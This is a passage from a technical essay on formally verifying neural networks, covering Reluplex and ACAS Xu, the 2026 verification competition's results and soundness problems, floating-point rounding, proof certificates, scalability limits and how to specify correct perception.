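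Even simple properties are hard to prove in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete by building networks that represent logic puzzles. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is true, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every problem in the large class NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

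### Sound, complete and locally robust

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete, and they would return "unknown" for the question "is y below 2.5?" Adding branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks, at least in theory.

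SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, reaches its verdicts by a kind of testing. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the output range it has found excludes a violation. Its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because the real range may be wider than the one it found.

The property that researchers check most often is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. For a classifier that gives each label k a score fₖ and assigns label c to the input x, it means

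for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ in every component i, f_c(x′) > fₖ(x′) for every other label k

A verifier adds a final layer that subtracts every other label's score from the chosen label's score. It can then use the methods above unchanged to prove that every difference stays positive. Local robustness does not require the label to be correct, so a network that confidently labels a lorry as open sky can be locally robust at that image.

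### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The field's standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns when another aircraft comes close. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified avionics hardware might not have enough memory. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks.

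The system has one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

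Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, not a camera image, so an engineer can define "straight ahead" or "far away" precisely. Property 3, for example, covers all encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft, with speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The two would meet in less than a second. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" in any of these encounters.

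Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. The times in the table cover only the problems they settled and are totals when a property applies to several networks.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
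| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | No "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | No "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved | 5.4 hours |
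| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | False | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, last advice weak right | Strong left turn | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved | 5.5 hours |

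The program Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU's input and output as two variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time, splitting a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. On eight easier problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and none of four SMT solvers solved more than two.

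Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. The remedy was to retrain the network. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these cannot exclude faults at points between those tested.

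They also checked the local robustness of one network around five arbitrary inputs. The proof time rose steeply with the size of the set. Around one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Around another, the network was robust at δ = 0.025 but not at δ = 0.05.

Nine years later, these checks are routine. The 2026 competition uses the same networks and properties but checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools solved every problem: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. On the first 45 problems, which appear to be property 1 on each of the networks, PyRAT never took more than three seconds. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on the ones it could prove. Part of the speedup comes from newer machines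 with graphics processors rather than from better algorithms.

The same results show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never splits, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries α-CROWN. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

These proofs cover only the network's advice. Proving that following it prevents a collision requires a separate argument about how the aircraft move.

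### When a "proved" verdict is wrong

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even so, eight of the 13 tools in the main track returned at least one incorrect result. Agate returned 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Agate, ACT and nnenum were penalised even on the ACAS Xu networks, which the field has studied for years. The five tools without an error included Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

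These numbers are an imperfect measure of false proofs because they also include missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes part of the tool's poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample does little harm, since anyone can run the network on it and see that it doesn't violate the property. A false proof is more dangerous because it provides no such input to check.

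The organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 problems about small vision transformers, ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, reported proofs for 123. The designers of this set had filtered out problems for which an attack finds a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. From the score alone, we can't tell whether ACT is very good at these networks or has a bug that makes it report false proofs.

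Two of the competition's problem sets are designed to catch such bugs. One of them, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 random logic formulas turned into networks with a construction inspired by *Reluplex*'s. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the right answer for each is known in advance. All of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error occurred on SAT ReLU.

SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's attack found none in these 60 problems, though it found 1,007 across the main track. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN had one, its only incorrect result in the competition.

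Two tools sometimes disagree even though neither has a bug. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. For the small network above, "y is at most 2" is true. But if x₁ may exceed its limit by 0.0001, then x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.0002. Under those rules, one tool could have proved the property, another could have refuted it, and both could have had their answers accepted.

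Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network themselves, with a fixed version of one program. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample counts against every tool that reported a proof. If it breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the outcome of a borderline case can still depend on which software runs the network.

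### Rounding, and the network that actually runs

The formulas above are written for exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0, while the same sum reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1.

Rounding can affect a proof in two places, the first being the verifier's own calculation. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Other tools round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the exact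 value.

Rounding also affects the network itself. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that even a verifier that makes no rounding errors proves a property of the network as defined in exact arithmetic, while the aircraft or car runs a floating-point version. The paper distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed network computes. None of the verifiers it examined was practically sound.

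Their argument needs only addition. If a verifier evaluates the sum above in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, it gets a range that contains only 1, with no rounding. A deployed network that adds in the other order gets 0, which is outside the proved range. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order may change from one run to the next, so to be safe, a verifier would have to cover every possible order.

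An attacker can exploit differences between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic a chip performs. If a unit computes 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on a particular chip, the attacker can build the rest of the network to misbehave when the unit outputs 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of arithmetic operations in this way, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

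How much does this matter for a network that nobody has tampered with? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked at a certifier that seemed about as trustworthy as software can be, since its code had been formally verified and it computed in exact fractions. It uses a quick test for local robustness. Let m be the margin by which the winning label's score beats another label's, and let L be a limit on how much this margin can change per unit of change in the input. The label then cannot change within a distance ε if

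m > L · ε

On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates, which are pairs of images that the certifier had certified as safe but to which the running network gave different labels. The distances involved were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the distances people use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through the test images found no false certificates.

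Murray then changed the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier to add one million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision, representable numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that affect the answer. The network was still right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a falsely certified neighbour within the standard distance. The equivalent attack on a classifier of small colour photographs succeeded for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

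So rounding looks like a minor risk for an honestly trained network and a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. The first conclusion is less certain, because Murray's search could have missed some cases and the networks were small image classifiers.

There are several ways to deal with rounding error. Murray calculates a separate limit on how far rounding can move the outputs for any nearby input, and requires the margin to exceed that limit as well. This check rejects all the false certificates found, and it rejects few genuine ones except on the colour photographs. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as another option, but this would mean changing the deployed network.

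### Proofs that a second program can check

Bugs in the verifier have a different remedy. A counterexample is easy to check because it comes with its own evidence, and a verifier can be made to supply evidence for its proofs too. This evidence is called a proof certificate. For a proof by branch and bound, it can list the branches and, for each one, the inequalities that add up to the bound. For the small network it would look like this:

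- Where z₁ ≤ 0, the output is at most z₂/2 + 1, which equals x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1. Adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the output is x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- Where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the output is 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checking program confirms that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and it works regardless of how the verifier chose its splits or slopes. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, so a proof of this kind can always be written down. The checker can also have bugs, but it is much shorter than a verifier, which makes it more realistic to verify formally.

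Certificates can get long. On property 1 of ACAS Xu, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, and each split would add a branch to the certificate. Even a correct certificate doesn't solve the deployment problem by itself, because a certificate in exact arithmetic can describe a network that no chip computes exactly.

Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as future work in 2017, and research on them has grown since. In 2026, the competition did not yet require a tool that reported "proved" to supply one, though Ladner and colleagues describe making such proofs compulsory as a longer-term goal.

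## How large a network can be verified?

The number of parameters in a network, the values adjusted during training, is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties in that network's problem set. On transformers about two thousand times smaller, it proved only 123 of 200 properties.

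The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
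| Aerospace object detector | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

### Large networks, small sets

VGG16 takes a photo of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Some of the 18 properties allow only one input to change, while others allow all of them to change. Ladner and colleagues don't give the number for each property, but α,β-CROWN needed 9 to 26 seconds for 15 of the properties and 17 to 18 minutes for the other three, so those three probably cover much larger sets. The problem set dates from 2022, when the largest properties changed just over 95,000 inputs. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks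 Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) explains that the program reading the property files could not handle changes to the whole image.

Researchers had proved properties of VGG16 even earlier, using very thin sets. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) started from a photo x₀ and an attack that changes it by d to fool the network. Each set contained the images

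x₀ + (l + δ) · d, with δ between 0 and a small maximum

where l is a fixed fraction of the attack. Only δ varies, so the set is a short line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions. With a small enough maximum, the tool proved VGG16 and its deeper relative VGG19 robust in reasonable time.

The lattice networks are easy to verify for a similar reason. Some have 67 million parameters, although many are zero. But they take only two inputs, so a verifier can divide a square of inputs into a million smaller squares if necessary, whereas halving the range of each of VGG16's inputs would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pieces. Vibecheck, the runner-up, never took more than 35 seconds on a lattice network.

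PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16 but none of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, which has only 275 parameters. The controller's properties concern whether it is stable across a whole region of positions and speeds, rather than in a tiny neighbourhood of one state.

Refuting a property is also much easier than proving one, because a single bad input is enough. Four tools refuted all six properties of the aerospace object detector, which has 1.2 million inputs, but this doesn't show that they could prove a true property of a network that size. The best evidence about proofs for detectors comes from a cut-down version of YOLO with a much smaller core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object.

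### Undecided units, depth and kind of layer

A ReLU unit adds no approximation error if its sum cannot change sign over the input set. In the two-input network with the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, if x₁ stays between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, both sums are positive and the output is exactly 2x₁. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, each sum can be positive or negative. Both units are then undecided, and the verifier has to approximate them or split the problem into cases. Larger input sets usually leave more units undecided.

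Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter makes properties harder to prove by adding undecided units without changing what the network computes. For example, a unit whose sum z lies between 1 and 3 always passes z on. The same value can be written as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

and both of these new units are undecided. A verifier that previously had z exactly may now get only an upper bound of z + 0.5. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems in a set based on this method, while PyRAT settled 94.

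Errors also grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that in interval propagation, the width of the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Suppose each layer of a network without ReLUs replaces x₁ and x₂ with their sum and difference. Two such layers double both inputs, so ten layers multiply them by 32. Interval arithmetic doubles the width of the range at every layer, so after ten layers the range is 1,024 times as wide. CROWN would be exact here because it propagates formulas instead of ranges, but in a real network each undecided ReLU adds some slack that later layers can magnify.

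Some kinds of layer are harder to verify than ReLUs. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function, which outputs −1 for negative sums and +1 for positive ones. A ReLU's approximation error shrinks as the range of its sum narrows around zero, but a sign function's output could still be either −1 or +1 for any range that includes both negative and positive numbers. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36, all but two in less than six seconds, so most of these properties are false. The nine unsettled ones appear to come mostly from the smallest of the five permitted image changes, where a proof would be most plausible.

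Transformers multiply computed quantities by each other, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. In attention, the network compares parts of its input through products and uses the results to decide how much each part contributes. If two quantities both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest flat bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when both are zero, although the true product is 0. For a ReLU over the same range, the gap between the bounds at zero is only 0.5. Splitting the range also helps less with products, because they remain curved on every piece, whereas a ReLU split at zero is a straight line on each half.

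### The convex barrier

Better straight lines can't remove all of this error, because the triangle around a ReLU is already the smallest convex shape (one without dents) that contains it. For the two-input network, triangles give an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. No method that encloses each unit separately in a convex shape can get below 3.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 years of processor time testing how much this matters in practice. They computed the best bounds that such methods allow on classifiers of digits and small photos. These bounds were not much better than those of existing fast methods, and there were still many images that the methods could not prove robust but that attacks could not fool either. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

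To get past it, a verifier can split units into cases or add constraints that involve several units together. In the two-input network, with a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of the two units, the constraint

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2

removes the error completely. Here the constraint is also the answer, but in a large network, constraints on a few hidden units can tighten the bound on the final output. α,β-CROWN derives some of them from what it learns while splitting. NeuralSAT records combinations of unit states that cannot occur and skips every later branch that contains one.

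These techniques reduce the number of branches, but in the worst case each additional undecided unit still doubles it.

### Memory

Verification on a graphics processor may run out of memory before it runs out of time. A computer that is only running a network can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next layer, but CROWN also has to keep the coefficients of its formulas for every problem it handles in parallel.

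In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 input values and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 gigabytes on one processor. When they split both the weights and the coefficients between two processors, each needed 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, this method made the bounds much looser.

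They also tried dividing only the weights. Each processor stored half of them, assembled each full layer just before using it, and then discarded the copy. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on networks with wide layers. With this method, they completed a branch-and-bound proof on the larger of the two CIFAR-100 classifiers.

During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes of the ReLU approximations, not the weights, took up most of the memory. Each branch can have its own slopes. If a network has a million undecided units and the verifier handles 1,000 branches at once, even one slope per unit requires storing a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore see dividing up the slopes as the main task for future work.

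### Networks trained for verification

Engineers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. In one method, the training program minimises a mixture of two errors,

(1 − κ) · error under attack + κ · worst error allowed by interval bounds

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The second term penalises the network for having loose bounds, even if its actual answers are right.

Konstantin Kaulen used this method for six classifiers in the competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photos in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. With a radius of 2/255, each colour value can change by up to two of the 255 steps between dark and bright, which people can hardly see.

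| Images and radius | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

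Training a network to be verifiable lowers its accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so 83.5% is a large drop, and the proofs cover only 66.0% of the images. At a radius of 8/255, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered photos.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on the unfinished cases, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although the verifier proved less about it. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out, using about 35 days of computing.

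### What complexity theory says after October 2026

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier that is fast in every case would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question. Until recently, a widely believed conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also gave reason to expect the worst case to take exponential time. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

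The hypothesis applies to verification because a small network can represent a 3-SAT problem. The competition's SAT ReLU set uses one hidden unit per condition and two per variable, so a problem with n variables and at most five conditions per variable needs at most 7n units. A verifier whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially with the number of units could solve such problems faster than the hypothesis allows.

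In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result and its computer-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents Anthropic's version, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lower bounds for verification that depend on the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. This doesn't prove that verification is easier, because an exponential lower bound could still be true for another reason.

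To use the new algorithm, verifiers would have to translate a network into a 3-SAT problem, which would make the problem much larger. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, each of which requires a multiplication. If representing the binary digits in each multiplication takes roughly 1,000 true-or-false variables, the formula has 13 million variables. Even if an algorithm needed only 2 to the power √n steps for n variables, it would take about 2³⁶⁰⁰ steps, while there are 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations of the network's 300 ReLUs to try. A method that applied the same idea directly to ReLUs might do better, but the 3-SAT result alone doesn't provide one.

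Worst-case theory is also a poor predictor of which problems are hard in practice. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100 problems in SAT ReLU, some with 100 variables, but they time out on image classifiers that were not designed to be hard.

### From small transformers to robot models

Many current robot models are transformers, so results on small vision transformers are more relevant to them than results on VGG16. The α,β-CROWN team simplified these vision transformers to make verification feasible. The networks have two or three layers, and the team replaced the usual layer normalisation, which divides by a computed quantity, with a simpler operation. The simplified networks correctly classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. In the verified property, each pixel value may change by at most one step on a 255-step scale.

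α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck 111. These shares understate how many images the tools can handle, because the team had removed those that a basic version of CROWN could prove easily. It had also removed images that an attack could fool, using 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each.

Because of this filtering, the scoring cannot confirm the 200 proofs reported by ACT, which came tenth overall. ACT typically took about a second per problem, even where α,β-CROWN found no answer within the 100-second limit. Yet on the CIFAR-100 classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. This looks more like a bug than a real advance, though only a counterexample or a checkable proof would settle it.

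Researchers have also begun to verify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It covers the first two of the model's 12 layers, using 480 queries from five sample texts about which parts of the text receive attention. In the first layer, a check takes about one second per sample. The bounds describe attention for inputs close to the samples, so they don't establish what text the model will produce. CROWN performed better than interval propagation on small models but worse on GPT-2, which suggests that success on small transformers may not carry over to larger ones.

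*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to language models. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. A verifier can pass a zonotope through a weighted sum exactly and needs to enlarge it only at nonlinear steps. The method is sound but incomplete, which the paper describes as the usual compromise for large networks.

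Written instructions pose another problem because text, unlike a pixel's value, can't change by small continuous amounts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every permitted text in the worst case. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁵ instructions of ten pieces. Verification is feasible only if the permitted texts have a structure the verifier can use, such as a fixed grammar of commands.

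The competition's safeNLP problems avoid most of this difficulty. A large language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the result. The tools verify only the small classifier, on boxes drawn around the numbers for several versions of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, but the proofs don't show that the numbers for every sentence with the same meaning will fall inside the box.

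OpenVLA, a robot-arm model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG16 and 100,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Its camera image has 150,528 values, the same number as VGG16's. The model produces each movement as a sequence of seven numbers and feeds each number back in before computing the next, so a proof would have to follow every sequence that a small change in the image might cause. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters.

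DAVE-2 has 250,000 parameters and simple convolutional layers, which is well within the range verifiers can handle, so a proof about small changes to one of its camera frames is realistic. Current results give no reason to expect a useful proof about the whole network for OpenVLA or Alpamayo 1.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI has made verifiers much easier to build, but writing one faster doesn't reduce the number of branches it has to check. Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, which had already won the competition in 2021. Vibecheck combines many known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers call "maybe new". Yet it has difficulty in much the same places as α,β-CROWN, and proved slightly fewer properties on both VGG16 and the vision transformers.

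AI has changed verification more for ordinary software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives several examples. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof within weeks. The article's author used Claude to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours; a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Claude has also proved security properties of 123 software libraries.

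A proof checker inspects every step of such a proof, so if the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof instead of giving a false guarantee, provided the checker is sound and the stated property is the right one. Having AI write the proofs removes much of the labour that used to make verified software expensive. This could make it easier to verify a robot's planner, its controller and the program that checks a neural network verifier's certificates.

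Ordinary code is easier to reason about because programmers write it in parts with definite purposes. A proof about a sorting program can use the fact that after each pass, the items processed so far are in order. The layers of a trained perception network come with no such facts, so a verifier has to work through millions of weights. AI might find a better way to do this, just as it found the unexpected 3-SAT algorithm, but it would still need a precise property to prove. A programmer can state that a library never reads outside its allotted memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of which pixel patterns show a pedestrian.

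## What counts as a correct answer for perception?

Whether a picture shows a pedestrian depends on what was in front of the camera, and the pixels don't always determine that. A life-size photo of a woman on the side of a bus can produce the same pixel values as a woman standing next to the bus. The two scenes need different answers to the same input, so no formula over pixels can be right every time.

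Even a formula that was nearly always right would be very hard to write. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an emergency braking system whose camera delivers 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values each. That allows 256^1,800,000 images, a number with more than four million digits. A classical correctness proof would need a formal definition of every type of road user in terms of these pixel values, and they call writing one extremely difficult, if not impossible. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the pedestrian detector.

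In practice, people mark the pedestrians in many photos, and these labels stand in for the definition. Seshia and colleagues note that the labels are often the only specification. Because a label covers only one image and a proof needs a claim about a whole set, researchers fall back on local robustness. This requires the same answer for every image whose pixel values all lie within δ of the original's, so nobody has to define a pedestrian.

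### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness doesn't require the network's original answer to be right. Verifiers can limit the check to photos that the network classifies correctly, but this relies on people having labelled those photos correctly.

It also covers very little beyond the photos in the sample. The roboticist Changliu Liu, in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, contrasts local robustness around sampled pictures of pandas with what one would really like to prove:

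for all x in P, f(x) = "panda"

where P is the set of all panda pictures. To use this formula, a verifier needs a description of P, which is the missing definition again.

The next frame of the same video may be outside the set of images the proof covers. Suppose asphalt has a pixel value of 0.2 and a white lane line has 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the picture moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the line change by 0.6. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition were checked for changes of 1/255, or about 0.004.

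Night and rain change nearly every pixel, and widening the set to include them doesn't help. Halving the brightness takes the asphalt from 0.2 to 0.1 and the line from 0.8 to 0.4, so δ has to be at least 0.4 to include the darker picture. Each asphalt pixel may then take any value from 0 to 0.6, and each line pixel any value from 0.4 to 1. Setting them all to 0.5 gives a grey image with no line. The set also contains random speckle that no camera would record on that road. A network that finds a lane line in all these images is useless, so a good network should fail the test, and we learn nothing from its failure about how it drives at night.

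A small change in the input should sometimes change the answer. Liu reports an experiment in which a network predicted what a worker next to a robot was about to do, such as reach for a part or assemble it. A program searched for slightly altered movements that changed the network's prediction and added them to the training data. When the program always kept the original label, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 58.5% as training went on. When a human expert checked the labels, accuracy rose to 92.0%. Some of the altered movements belonged to the other class, so the specification was wrong to require the same answer for them.

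### Brightness and contrast

Instead of letting every pixel vary independently, one can describe a realistic change with a few numbers. For brightness and contrast, two are enough:

x′ᵢ = c · xᵢ + b

Here c scales the differences between pixels, and b makes the whole picture lighter or darker. Setting c = 0.5 and b = 0 still puts the asphalt at 0.1 and the line at 0.4, but the set no longer contains the blank grey image unless c can be zero.

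A verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer of the network, with c and b as its inputs and the photo's pixel values as its weights. The problem then has only two inputs, however large the photo is, so splitting their ranges into small pieces becomes practical. Pixel values that would fall outside 0 to 1 need clipping, which takes two more ReLUs per pixel.

The drawback is that the formula applies the same c and b to the whole image, so no choice of values can reproduce these effects of driving at night: headlights brighten the road nearby and leave the verge dark, wet asphalt reflects the traffic lights, and the sensor adds noise.

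### Moving the camera

Geometry gives an equally exact description of some camera movements. If the camera looks at a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, the new position of every point follows from

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K describes the camera's optics, R its rotation and t its displacement, while n is the direction the surface faces and d its distance. H, called a homography, is a table of nine numbers that maps the old picture to the new one. For a pure sideways turn by an angle ψ, the formula reduces to

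p₀ = f · tan(ψ + arctan(p/f))

where p is a pixel's horizontal distance from the centre of the new picture, p₀ is where the same point was in the old one, and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a turn of one degree moves the centre of the picture by about 17 pixels and a point 500 pixels off-centre by 22.

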